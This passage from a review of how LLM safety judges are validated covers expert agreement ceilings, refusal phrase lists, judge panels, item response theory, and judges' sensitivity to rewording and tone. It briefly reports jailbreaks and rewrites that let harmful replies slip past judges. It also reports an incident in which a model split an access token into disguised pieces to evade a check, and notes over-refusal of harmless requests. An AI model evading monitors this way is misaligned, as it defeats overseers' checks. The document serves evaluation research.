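The coefficients may also overstate the disagreement. An intraclass correlation falls when the items are of similar quality, much as kappa falls when nearly every label is the same. If most of the replies were reasonably good, half-point differences between psychiatrists could be larger than the differences between replies. The same three psychiatrists would probably have produced higher coefficients on a set that included some plainly dangerous replies.

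Psychiatrists also disagree when they have a patient in front of them. Jafari and colleagues note that in field trials of the main American diagnostic manual, agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis. Psychiatrists have far less information when they judge a short text from a chatbot, and psychiatrist B said that no equivalent of a blood test exists for a good response.

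### How disagreement caps a judge's score

When experts make mistakes, even a perfect judge will sometimes disagree with them. Suppose two experts each pick the safer of two replies. Each is right with probability *p*, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the share of pairs on which they agree, *A*, is:

*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = *A*

Solving for *p*, and taking the solution above one half, gives:

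*p* = (1 + √(2*A* − 1)) / 2

A perfect judge matches an expert exactly when the expert is right, so the highest agreement it can expect with a single expert is also *p*. When the label is the majority choice of three experts, the ceiling is *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*), shown in the last column of the table.

| Two experts agree (*A*) | Ceiling against one expert (*p*) | Ceiling against the majority of three |
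|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| 0.7 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The formula assumes that all pairs are equally hard. If experts always agree on 60% of pairs and split evenly on the other 40%, two of them will agree 80% of the time. A perfect judge will also match a single expert 80% of the time, whereas the formula gives 89%. When difficulty varies, the ceiling lies between *A* and *p*.

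"Right" here means only "consistent with what the experts' judgements have in common", which may include a shared bias, such as a preference for longer replies.

How often experts agree with each other affects how to interpret a judge's agreement with them. Artiles, Weiss and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to judge research reports written by an automated system in *The Alien Space of Science* (2026). To check the judge, they recruited 50 people online, screened for a graduate degree and relevant expertise. Each person compared one pair of reports, and five people assessed each of the ten pairs. The judge agreed with individual experts on 68% of these judgements, while two experts agreed with each other only 58% of the time.

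At first sight, 68% looks mediocre. But agreement of 58% between experts gives *p* = 0.70, so a perfect judge could expect to match one expert only about 70% of the time. If the judge is right with probability *q*, its expected agreement with an expert is:

0.7*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*) = 0.68

This gives *q* = 0.95, which would make the judge much more accurate than a single expert. The judge also matched the majority of the five experts on 8 of the 10 pairs, and a perfect judge would match about 8.4 on average.

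But ten pairs are far too few to establish this. The 95% interval for the 68% runs from 54% to 80%. Even if the 58% were exact, *q* could be as low as 0.60, below the experts' 0.70, or as high as 1. The experts also had varied backgrounds and judged only one pair each, so some of their disagreement may come from haste or unfamiliarity.

For scores on a scale, the corresponding ceiling is the square root of the correlation between two experts. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) reports 488 ratings of chatbot messages by 27 clinicians. Two clinicians' ratings of the same message correlated at 0.41, and the judge's ratings correlated with a clinician's at 0.49. The judge therefore agreed with a clinician more closely than a second clinician did, but it had clear room to improve before reaching the ceiling of √0.41, or about 0.64.

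A judge can match experts as well as they match each other and still be biased. In *Beyond Better Ideas*, Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) had people and four models score 70 research proposals by student teams. The best model, GPT-4.1, put pairs of proposals in the same order as the human panel's average 80.5% of the time. Individual reviewers did so 83.1% of the time, a figure raised by the inclusion of their own rankings in that average. Yet GPT-4.1 gave proposals written with AI assistance 0.13 points more on average than the rest, while the human reviewers gave both groups the same average score. The difference between the model's gap and the reviewers' narrowly missed statistical significance, but a judge could easily have a bias of this size and still show a good agreement rate.

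### Error and difference of standards

Averaging over more raters reduces random error. But if the raters hold different standards, the average depends on the mix of standards on the panel.

For example, A's average score for boundaries was 3.8 and C's was 2.1, which average to about 3.0. If two more psychiatrists who thought like A joined, the average would rise to about 3.4, even though the replies were the same. Jafari and colleagues therefore see averaging as a policy choice, because it produces a standard that none of the experts holds.

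When experts' standards differ only in strictness, the difference doesn't affect the ranking, and a team could correct for it. But C gave nearly every reply the same score for boundaries, so no correction could recover A's ranking from C's scores.

A single expert can also find more than one label defensible. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, study this problem, which the published version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, calls "rating indeterminacy". They separate three reasons why labels vary:

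1. Raters interpret the item or the criteria differently.
2. Raters make mistakes, for example through inattention.
3. Raters who find several labels reasonable have to pick one.

Suppose clinicians must label a borderline reply either "safe" or "harmful", and 70% choose "safe" while 30% choose "harmful". If each of them is certain, only 30% would accept the label "harmful". If they all find both labels reasonable and 70% lean towards "safe", all of them would accept it. A team that blocks any reply that at least half of clinicians would accept as "harmful" should block this one only in the second case. The forced choices are the same in both cases, so the team can't use them to tell which case it faces.

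Guerdan and colleagues propose asking raters to select every label they consider reasonable, which they call a response set. For yes/no questions, raters can do this with a "maybe" option that means both answers are reasonable. In their simulations, one rating per item with this option was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings without it.

They also tested five judges on online comments that people had already labelled for toxicity. Claude Sonnet 3.5 agreed most often with the most common label, which is the usual test for choosing a judge. Whether it was the best choice depended on how many of the people who answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". If up to 20% would have, Sonnet was the best of the five. If 30% would have, Sonnet made the same allow-or-block decisions as people on only 55% of comments, compared with 84% for Mistral Small. The true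 percentage can't be worked out from the original labels, so the example shows only that the usual test can lead to a much worse choice of judge.

### More raters and clearer criteria

None of this makes a proxy better than experts. Citations are noisy too, and a paper has only one citation count, while a team can always ask another expert. The Wellcome scores allow a rough comparison. If two assessors correlate at *r* and their errors are independent, the average of *k* assessors correlates with their shared view at:

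√[*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)]

If two assessors' scores correlate at *r* = 0.36, one assessor's scores should correlate at 0.60 with the average of a very large panel, the mean of two assessors' scores at 0.73, and the mean of five at 0.86. Citations correlated at 0.38 with a single assessor's scores. Dividing by 0.60 to allow for that assessor's errors gives about 0.63, so citations would be slightly better than one assessor but worse than two. Holding the journal's impact factor constant lowers the figures to 0.39 for one assessor, 0.51 for two and 0.39 for citations, so two assessors still do better than citations.

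Hiding the journal's name from assessors would help reduce the journal effect, much as Jafari and colleagues hid the names of the chatbots. Adding assessors wouldn't solve the problem, because assessors who can all see the name will share the same bias. The REF had two experts assess each output and confer, but didn't hide the journal.

Clearer criteria may also help. In an early trial of VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide, 15 clinicians rated simulated conversations. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) reports that pairs of clinicians gave the same rating only 36% to 48% of the time, depending on the question. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) reports a reliability of 0.77 among six clinicians in a later round that used a structured scoring guide. The two rounds used different measures, conversations and clinicians, so the guide may not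 explain all of the difference. Still, poor agreement in one study doesn't mean that clinicians can't agree.

Experts can still disagree when they have detailed criteria. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of chatbots in conversations with adolescents, three clinicians first decided whether each criterion applied and then whether the chatbot had met it. Their agreement was 0.55 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The researchers attribute the disagreement to real differences in clinical judgement about when a criterion applies.

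Jafari and colleagues doubt that longer training would have made their psychiatrists agree more, and worry that it might produce conformity instead of better judgement. They still consider expert evaluation essential. They recommend that teams report how well their experts agree, ask each expert to state their outlook before rating, and keep ratings from experts with different outlooks separate.

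A team could also split a disputed criterion into a factual question and a policy question. A and C would probably agree almost every time on whether a reply tells the user that it comes from an AI and not a professional. The team would then have to decide whether a safe reply must do so, and defend that decision. A keyword rule that searched replies for "I'm an AI" would be perfectly consistent and would probably match C's boundaries scores well. But a team that adopted it to escape the experts' disagreement would be taking C's side without considering A's reasons.

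## What stands in for expert labels when safety judges are checked, and what does each substitute miss?

Because expert labels are expensive, teams often check their judges against something cheaper. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that people often confuse measures such as refusal rates with real-world outcomes. They note that halving a model's toxicity score may not halve the harm it does. A team that checks its judge against a refusal rate is therefore relying on a second proxy for those outcomes, in addition to the judge itself.

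### Searching for a refusal

The simplest substitute is a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". A program counts a reply to a harmful request as a refusal if it contains one of these phrases, and as harmful otherwise. Like the keyword rule that looks for a crisis line, this method is easy to run and consistent, but it only measures whether the reply uses the words of a refusal.

Suppose someone asks how to make a poison and the model tells them to choose the ingredients carefully and mix them well. A program that looks for refusals finds none and records the reply as harmful, though it would help nobody.

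In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly and colleagues (2024) compared automatic scoring methods with human ratings. The simple methods overstated how often jailbreaks, which are requests phrased to get around a model's safety training, produced useful harmful information. Some jailbreaks also made the models less capable, so the models complied but gave poor answers. In the paper's own method, StrongREJECT, a judge checks whether the model refused and, if it didn't, rates how specific and convincing the answer was. Refusals score zero and vague answers score little, which brought the scores much closer to the human ratings.

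StrongREJECT was a clear improvement, but a reader without the right training can find a recipe specific and convincing even if it doesn't work. Yu and colleagues also list StrongREJECT among the benchmarks whose severity scales rest on their authors' judgement. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those justified the levels with earlier research, industry standards or usage policies.

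Many benchmarks now use a judge instead of a phrase list. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied eight safety benchmarks. Four use language models for scoring, and two still use string matching, including a health benchmark from 2026.

Phrase lists can also miss harm. In Reynolds's pilot, one model refused to reveal a dummy password but repeated it while explaining why. A phrase list would have marked this reply as safe.

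### Using the prompt's category

A team can also sort its prompts into harmful and harmless before the test, then count any answer to a harmful prompt and any refusal of a harmless one as a failure. The team makes only one decision per prompt, however many models it tests, but it still needs a way to detect refusals.

Several benchmarks in the study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues work this way. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench reward a model for refusing harmful requests, while OR-Bench-Hard rewards it for answering harmless requests that look harmful. Models that did well on HarmBench or SORRY-Bench tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. A model can therefore raise its HarmBench score by refusing more requests of every kind, including harmless ones.

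The prompt's category doesn't measure the quality of an answer. The man with the radiator isn't making a harmful request, so a test based on the category would count answering him as correct. It would pass the reply that helps him prepare the confrontation as well as a good reply. With a harmful request, a model might decline the dangerous part and help safely with the rest, but the label can't record that combination.

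Judges can also disagree about a prompt's category. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* had six judges sort 300 English prompts, most of them requests for advice in regulated fields such as finance. Llama-3.3-70B labeled 81% of the prompts safe, while Gemma-3-27B labeled only 13% safe and put 59% in a middle category for requests with both good and bad uses. On a second set of prompts about violence, crime and similar topics, every judge labeled fewer than 10% safe. The prompt's category is therefore a more dependable label for blatant requests than for borderline ones.

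### Labels from crowd workers and authors

Crowd workers are people paid online to label text, usually without special training. They cost much less than clinicians and can label thousands of replies in a few days. Their labels show how a reply looks to an ordinary reader, which is sometimes what matters, as when judging whether a reply is insulting. But an ordinary reader may not know that endorsing a delusion is dangerous or that a step in a toxin recipe would fail. In the RAND pilot by Dev and colleagues, the best judge was already about as accurate as people without special expertise, so crowd labels may be no better than the judge they are meant to check.

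When workers share a bias, adding more of them can make the majority label less accurate. If a warm tone and a helpline number mean that each worker labels a reply correctly only 40% of the time, the majority label from five workers working independently will be correct 32% of the time.

Researchers often label the outputs themselves. This may take only a few hours, and they know exactly what the criteria mean. But comparing the judge with their labels only tests whether it applies the criteria as they do, so it won't reveal mistakes in their own idea of a good answer.

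Reynolds wrote 18 test items and the expected behaviour for each, then labelled the 54 outputs from three models. One item told the models to follow "the previous instruction" when this could refer to either of two instructions. He expected them to ask which one was meant, but two models chose one instruction and the third chose the other. He labelled all three outputs as capability failures, then later decided that his expected answer needed review. The judge had matched two of these three labels, and he no longer counts those matches as evidence that it works.

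Safety risk was not the judge's only weak point. It mostly did little better than a constant answer, meaning the most common label given to every output:

| What Reynolds labelled | Judge's agreement | Constant answer's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model refused | 98.1% | 96.3% |
| Whether it followed the policy | 88.9% | 85.2% |
| Type of risk | 83.3% | 81.5% |
| Cause of any failure | 77.8% | 66.7% |
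| Level of safety risk | 72.2% | 79.6% |
| Whether it completed the task | 66.7% | 66.7% |

The judge was tested under favourable conditions, because it could see the expected behaviour for every item. Of the 11 outputs that Reynolds had marked as partial successes, it still called 10 full successes and none partial.

Reynolds then tested three judges, each with and without the expected behaviour. The best one, Mistral Small, agreed with him on task completion 77.8% of the time when given the expected behaviour. But it never used the label "partial" in that test, so it reached that score without making a distinction he wanted to measure. It also found six of the seven policy-breaking outputs with the expected behaviour, but only three without it. The test had only 18 items, so the size of this effect is very uncertain.

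### Another model's verdict

A second judge can stand in for expert labels at little extra cost. If the two judges agree, they apply similar standards, but they may also make the same mistakes.

In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) tested a patch for open models that became less safe after further training. A panel of three judges, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, labelled 275,966 outputs, and the study used the majority label. All three judges agreed on only 22.4% of the outputs. Agreement between pairs of judges was 53.5%, 49.0% and 36.2%.

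We can work out how often the panel split. An output on which all three judges agree counts towards all three pairwise figures, while one on which exactly two agree counts towards only one. The pairwise figures add up to 138.7%, so the share of outputs with a two-to-one vote is:

138.7% − 3 × 22.4% = 71.5%

The judges gave three different labels to the remaining 6.1%, and a fixed priority based on the judges' size decided the final label. For the 71.5%, one changed vote could have changed the result.

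The panel's three judges were unanimous 22.4% of the time. Three tossed coins would all land the same way 25% of the time, so on yes/no questions the panel would have been unanimous less often than coins. The 22.4% includes multiple-choice questions, on which the judges agreed more often than on open-ended requests about safety and hacking. Agreement this low suggests that the judges lean in different directions and don't just make random errors.

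The choice of judge also affected the study's conclusions. When Han and Takahashi used one judge's labels instead of the majority's, the patch's measured effect on safety could change from a gain to a loss. They therefore treat the exact size of the improvement as uncertain and rely on the majority for its direction. But without human labels, we can't tell whether the majority was right either. In one case, the majority counted a reply as harmful although it began "I'm sorry but I cannot assist". In another, it counted an ordinary answer about Pikachu's first appearance as a refusal. (The first reply may have turned harmful later on.)

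Judges can also disagree because they follow different policies. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* had six judges answer six yes/no questions about each reply, including whether it was safe, helpful or a refusal. On whether the English advice was safe, pairs of judges agreed 74% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha was −0.04, no better than chance. On whether the replies about violence and crime were safe, they agreed 92% of the time, and alpha was 0.60.

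Much of the disagreement about advice came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which labeled most of the replies unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice in regulated fields. If five judges passed every reply and a sixth failed every reply, 10 of the 15 pairs would always agree, so raw agreement would be 67% and alpha about −0.2, not far from the actual results. A vote would hide the disagreement over whether language models should give such advice, because the five would always outvote the sixth.

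GPT-4o Mini, by contrast, gave the same safety verdict to every piece of advice in all six languages tested, so its perfect consistency was uninformative. It was also judging replies it had written itself.

### An agreement figure from an earlier study

Instead of collecting labels, a team can cite a study in which a similar judge agreed with people. That result may be sound, but it measures agreement on different outputs, often with different instructions.

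Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, trained models to reason about why a request is harmful before they refuse it. GPT-4o judged the results. On average, the share of harmful outputs from one Llama model fell from 39% before any safety training to 0.81% afterwards. To justify the choice of judge, the researchers cite an earlier finding that GPT-4o agrees with people about 80% of the time. That finding comes from the paper that introduced SORRY-Bench, the set of requests they used for testing, so it is more relevant than many borrowed figures. But they applied it to the outputs of newly trained models, and their judge followed its own instructions. (As printed, one band of its scale from 0 to 1 runs from 0 to 2.5.)

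An 80% agreement rate with human labellers would not support a judge's finding that 0.81% of outputs were harmful. If the 80% rate held for these outputs, the judge and the labellers would disagree on 20% of them. False alarms could account for at most 0.81 percentage points of the disagreement, so the other 19 points or more would be harmful outputs that the judge passed. The labellers would therefore call between 19% and 21% of the outputs harmful.

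Agreement on these outputs is probably much higher than 80%, because plain refusals are easy to label. But we can't tell how much higher from the borrowed figure, and a few missed harms would matter a lot when the reported rate is below 1%.

Hu and colleagues also tested the judge by rewording its instructions. The scores before and after correlated at 0.91 when the judge saw only the final response, 0.58 when it saw only the reasoning, and 0.67 when it saw both. They consider this consistent, but the 0.67 applies to their main harmfulness score, and a correlation of that size means one set of scores accounts for less than half the variance in the other. The test measures only the judge's consistency, so even a perfect result would not have shown that it agreed with people. The judge, GPT-4o, also scored the outputs used for training, so the models may partly have learned to avoid whatever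 it marks down.

### Validation without labels

Sometimes no suitable labels exist. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, give the example of a Norwegian public agency that must choose between language models but has no Norwegian safety benchmark. In their tool, SimpleAudit, an auditor model plays a user talking to the tested model, and a separate judge model then rates the conversation from 0 (the most severe failure) to 4. The tool converts the average rating to a score out of 100.

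They propose three checks that need no labels:

1. **Does the score respond to a known difference?** The researchers compared ordinary models with versions whose tendency to refuse had been removed. If one picks a run of each at random, the ordinary version should get the higher score. With a capable auditor and judge, this happened between 89% and 100% of the time.
2. **Does the score depend mainly on the tested model?** They calculated partial η² for the tested model, the auditor and the judge. This measures how much variation one part of the set-up explains, as a share of that variation plus whatever no part explains. It was 0.52 for the tested model, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. (Each share has a different denominator, so the three can add up to more than 1.)
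3. **Is the score stable?** They ran each test ten times and compared averages of fewer runs with the average of all ten. For ordinary models, one run was typically 8.3 points away from the ten-run average, and an average of nine runs was only 0.9 points away.

The third result is weaker than it looks, because the average of nine runs and the average of ten share nine runs. If the runs are independent, the typical gap between an average of *k* runs and the average of all ten is proportional to:

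√(1/*k* − 1/10)

This is exactly nine times smaller for nine runs than for one (8.3 / 9 ≈ 0.9). Any equally noisy score would show the same improvement. A comparison with ten fresh runs would be more useful. By the same reasoning, two separate ten-run averages would typically differ by about 4 points. The researchers want to interpret differences of 5 to 20 points, so the smaller ones deserve caution.

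The three checks can still expose a bad tool. The researchers applied them to Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic that rates conversations on 38 dimensions. The "concerning" dimension passed all three checks, but some others failed because they measured something unrelated to safety or almost never registered anything.

But a phrase list would probably pass too. The two versions in the first check differ mainly in how often they refuse, and a phrase list detects refusals. Its results would also depend heavily on the tested model, and it would label the same replies the same way every time. A tool could therefore pass all three checks and still approve the radiator reply, since neither version of the model is likely to refuse to answer the man.

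Gautam and colleagues acknowledge that the contrast covers only refusal training, and that the checks don't show whether a score reflects safety in real use. They suggest testing the method on deliberately bad scoring tools and comparing it with human judgement.

The paper also compared smaller judges with GPT-5. Of the conversations GPT-5 had rated as high or critical failures, the smallest judge gave 44% a passing or low-severity rating, and the two largest did so for about 10%. When GPT-5 scored the conversations again, it did so for 4%. This is good evidence against the smallest judge, but a larger judge that repeated GPT-5's mistakes would still appear highly accurate.

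In the Norwegian test, a local model called Borealis scored higher than Google's Gemma 3 at all four sizes, although the smallest pair differed by 0.8 points. The best model scored 43.7 out of 100. The agency could use these results to choose between the two, but not to decide whether either is safe enough for the public.

### Putting benchmarks on a common scale

Item response theory is a set of statistical methods from educational testing. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues applied it to the eight benchmarks, with 192 language models as the test-takers and 5,067 usable prompts as the questions. The probability that a model gives the reply a benchmark rewards is:

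P = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the prompt's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the prompt separates stronger models from weaker ones. If *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, models with abilities of 0, 1 and 2 give the rewarded reply about 12%, 50% and 88% of the time, respectively. Prompts that nearly all models pass, or nearly all fail, do little to distinguish between models, so a team can drop them.

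For several benchmarks, about ten well-chosen prompts were enough to estimate a model's full score, which cut costs by 97% to 99%. The method can also flag odd patterns. When the researchers told models to be extremely cautious on some of the prompts, a test for improbable answers caught at least 80% of these runs while wrongly flagging 10% of ordinary ones.

But the method accepts whatever labels it gets. Suppose someone swapped every right and wrong answer. The probability of the new "right" answer would be:

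1 − P = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*((−*θ*) − (−*b*))))

This is the same formula with the signs of *θ* and *b* reversed, so it fits the data equally well. We therefore can't determine from the statistics which end of the scale is safe. That information comes from the benchmark, where it may be based on the prompt's category.

The study found that a single safety ability explained only 47% of the variation among models, while three abilities explained 77%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues named the three after the benchmarks that went together. But these groups also match the way the benchmarks were scored:

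| Ability | Benchmarks | Scored by |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB and OR-Bench-Hard | Language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer | Other trained text models |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC | String matching |

AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer are each grouped with a benchmark that was scored in a similar way, rather than with HarmBench in the first group, even though both test whether models refuse harmful requests. The three groups may therefore partly reflect differences in scoring rather than different kinds of safety. The benchmarks also differ in content, which could also explain the grouping. Scoring the same replies with a second method would help separate the two explanations.

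Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that their names for the abilities are not validated concepts. They add that a short test can reproduce a long test's result without showing that either predicts how safely a model will behave in use.

### When the cheap label is the target

Some safety criteria are matters of fact that a program can check. For example, a program can check whether a model deleted a file by comparing the folder before and after. An expert would have to look at the same folder, so the program's label isn't a proxy for an expert's verdict, and a judge that disagrees with it is wrong.

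In Reynolds's pilot, a simple rule-based check put 11 of the 54 outputs in its high-priority group, including all seven that broke the policy. The original judge found only three of the seven. The rules did worse on task completion, which required interpretation. Eight of the outputs they marked as low priority had not fully completed the task. A team could still use such rules to decide which outputs a person reads first.

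Even a factual check can miss a problem if it tests the wrong fact. Reynolds describes an incident reported by OpenAI in which a model split an access token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when it needed the token. The complete token never appeared as one piece of text, so a search for it would have found nothing. Checking whether anyone had used the token to log in would have been closer to what the team cared about.

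The file test has a similar limit. A program can check whether the model deleted a file, but the criterion may be that the model must not delete files without permission. If the user asked it to "clean up the old versions", someone has to decide whether that request covered the file.

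## Does a judge's agreement survive a change of style, topic or model?

In Clinical Medicine, ChatGPT seemed to give higher scores to abstracts that made bold claims and to underrate plain reports of trials. If so, its agreement with the panel depended partly on the writing style of the sampled abstracts and could differ in another sample. Some safety judges have the same problem and miss far more harmful replies when only the style changes, while others are barely affected.

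### Complex wording in abstracts

Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, looked for features of abstracts that have little to do with research quality but are still associated with ChatGPT's scores. For 99,277 journal articles from the 2021 REF, they averaged the scores from three versions of ChatGPT. They measured each abstract's length, words per sentence, syllables per word and Flesch–Kincaid grade, which combines sentence length and syllables per word to estimate the school grade needed to read the text. They then compared how strongly each feature was associated with ChatGPT's scores and with the experts' scores.

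In Clinical Medicine, the Flesch–Kincaid grade correlated at 0.353 with ChatGPT's scores but at only 0.069 with the departmental means. Much of this difference may arise because the departmental means are a weak proxy. Dividing 0.069 by the means' ceiling of 0.226 in this field gives about 0.31, so the panel may have favoured complex abstracts nearly as much as ChatGPT did.

A smaller comparison by Kousha and Thelwall avoids this problem. It uses scores that Thelwall himself gave to 500 of the medical articles. The grade correlated at 0.124 with his scores and at 0.329 with ChatGPT's. This is better evidence of a difference, although it relies on one person who is not a medical expert, and random errors in his scores would lower the 0.124 somewhat.

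The direction of the correlations in other fields also helps, because averaging over departments can shrink a correlation but shouldn't reverse it. Harder-to-read abstracts went with significantly higher ChatGPT scores in 23 of the 34 fields and significantly lower ones in one. They went with significantly higher departmental means in nine fields and significantly lower ones in six. Those six included politics, education and several humanities, so ChatGPT and the experts probably respond differently to complex writing in those fields.

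This doesn't show that complex wording caused the higher scores, since some research may need longer words. Safety researchers have tested causation more directly by rewriting chatbot replies.

### Changing the style and keeping the content

The judge that passed the radiator reply cited its warm tone. A team could delete the sympathetic opening, keep the advice about confronting the neighbours, and run the judge again. A clinician would fail both versions. If the judge fails the edited version, the tone probably swayed its first verdict.

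A full test of this kind has five steps:

1. Collect outputs that experts have already labelled.
2. Change one surface feature, such as the tone or layout, and leave the content alone.
3. Ask people to confirm that the labels still hold.
4. Run the judge on both versions and count the verdicts that change.
5. Run the judge again on the unchanged outputs, to see how many verdicts change by chance.

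If both versions deserve the same label, a changed yes/no verdict means that the judge got one of them wrong.

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) followed most of these steps with four open safety judges. They took 100 replies, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one as a bulleted list, a formal news item and a story. People who had not seen the original labels then labelled the new versions, and their labels matched the originals at least 99% of the time. The table shows the false-negative rate, the share of harmful replies that a judge passed.

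| Judge | Original | List | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |

There were only 50 harmful replies, so each one counts for two percentage points. The HarmBench judge missed 12 more replies when they read like stories, which is unlikely to be due to chance. WildGuard missed five more, which could more easily be due to chance.

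The HarmBench judge's overall accuracy fell modestly on the stories, from 83% to 75%, but the share of harmful replies it missed tripled. Accuracy understated this change because the judge missed 12 more harmful replies but also raised four fewer false alarms, which partly offset the extra misses.

In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 LLM judges on 2,303 pairs of replies, asking which reply in each pair was safer. In one test, they added an apology to the start of a reply and asked each judge to compare it with the original, counting a tie as the right answer. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic version almost every time, with a net preference of 97% in the paper's table and 98% in its text. Command R had a net preference of 49% for the version without the apology, and Command R Plus was almost unaffected.

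The two replies were identical except for the apology, so even a slight bias towards apologies could decide every comparison. The 97% preference therefore doesn't mean that 97% of this judge's ordinary verdicts are wrong. In a more realistic test, the researchers compared replies from two different models and added the apology to one model's replies. This changed the models' win rates by up to 15 percentage points, and by more than two points for nine of the 11 judges. A 15-point shift could turn a tie between two equally safe chatbots into a 65–35 win for the more apologetic one.

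The order of the replies mattered even more, changing win rates by up to 29 points, while longer wording changed them by at most two. Judges that agreed more often with people were not reliably less sensitive to these features. A panel of three judges, chosen partly for their opposing biases, reacted less than most single judges but was still affected.

The third step, confirming the labels, is easy to skip. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* used a model to rewrite each of 300 pieces of advice in ten ways, and nobody relabelled the results. Gemini 2.5 Flash's safety verdicts on different versions of the same advice matched only 77.9% of the time. But one of the ten rewrites made the recommendation more forceful and another made it more cautious. Confident advice about a loan may be less safe than hedged advice, so some of the changed verdicts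 may have been right.

### A hundred harmful replies in a dry tone

Suppose experts have labelled 100 vividly worded replies as harmful, and a judge flags 90 of them. A team rewrites every reply in a dry, technical tone, and the experts confirm that all 100 are still harmful. The judge now passes 25 replies that it had flagged and flags 5 that it had passed, so 30 verdicts change and its sensitivity falls from 90% to 70%. If running the judge twice on the original replies changes only four verdicts, random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the 30 changes.

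Such a judge would also make a chatbot that writes drily look safer than an equally harmful one that writes vividly.

A proxy can't reveal this fault if it reacts to tone as the judge does. For example, the proxy might be a keyword rule that looks for alarming words. If the rewriting removed those words from the same replies that the judge passes, the rule and the judge could agree on all 100 dry replies while both miss 30 harmful ones.

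A proxy that ignores tone would be more useful, because it would start to disagree with the judge after the rewriting. The team would then know that something was wrong, but not whether the problem was in the judge or the proxy. Disagreement with citations may have been such a warning in medicine. Kousha and Thelwall found that, in several biomedical and scientific fields, papers with more complex abstracts tended to have higher ChatGPT scores but usually slightly lower citation rates. Some of the disagreement between ChatGPT and citations may therefore reflect a real weakness in ChatGPT, although citations have weaknesses too.

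Expert labels also can't show how a judge performs on a style they don't cover. Labels for the vivid replies would correctly put the judge's sensitivity at 90%, and labelling another thousand vivid replies would make that figure more precise without revealing the 70% sensitivity on dry replies. A set with both styles would reveal the difference only if the team calculated sensitivity separately for each. If half the replies were dry, the overall figure would be 80%, which might look good enough.

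A judge may still work on some kinds of output that nobody has tested it on. LLaMA Guard 3, for example, was no more likely to miss harm in stories than in the original replies, but only a test on stories could establish that. Similarly, evidence that a surrogate endpoint works for one class of drugs doesn't establish whether it works for another.

### New models, prompts and topics

In practice, style, topic and tested model often change together. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) audited judges against 6,642 human labels of outputs from four open models, using five methods of eliciting harmful replies. The HarmBench judge, which had been right 83% of the time on the original replies in *Know Thy Judge*, was one of those audited. For direct harmful requests, it judged 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's outputs correctly and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. The researchers had balanced harmful and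 harmless outputs, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

These figures, including the near-chance accuracy, make the judge look worse than it would in ordinary use, because people labelled only the outputs that another judge had already flagged. This saved effort but left out most of the plain refusals, which any judge would get right. People found 1,437 of the flagged outputs harmful, or about 22%. (The paper gives the same counts but swaps the two percentages.) The gap between the two tested models is harder to dismiss, although the judge that flagged the outputs may have selected different kinds from each model.

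The judges' accuracy also depended on the request. The audit used 100 harmful requests, and keeping only the 41 that judges handled best raised their average accuracy to 70%. A benchmark limited to those requests would be more dependable, but it could leave out the kinds of harm that judges are worst at recognising.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, tested seven safety judges on 37,660 Chinese replies from four recent models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5. The models had answered 538 plain prompts about risky subjects and 8,877 versions that the researchers had disguised or reworded. On the plain prompts, the judges mostly disagreed with the reference labels less than 8% of the time. On the reworded ones, six of the seven disagreed between 14% and 24% of the time, depending on the topic. (The seventh, PolyGuard, raised so many false alarms that it did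 badly on both.)

That increase is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models also gave many more unsafe replies to the reworded prompts. A judge that marked every reply safe would behave the same way on both sets of prompts, yet by the paper's counts it would have disagreed with the labels on about 2% of the replies to plain prompts and 20% of the replies to reworded ones.

Sensitivity is more informative here. The best judge caught 63.5% of the unsafe replies to reworded prompts, and WildGuard caught 23.1%. We can't say how far these figures had fallen, because the plain prompts produced only about 39 unsafe replies in total. Sensitivity varied greatly with the type of rewording, and no judge caught more than 27% of the unsafe replies for the two types that caused the most trouble. Other language models supplied most of the reference labels and three experts checked samples, so better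 labels may change the exact figures.

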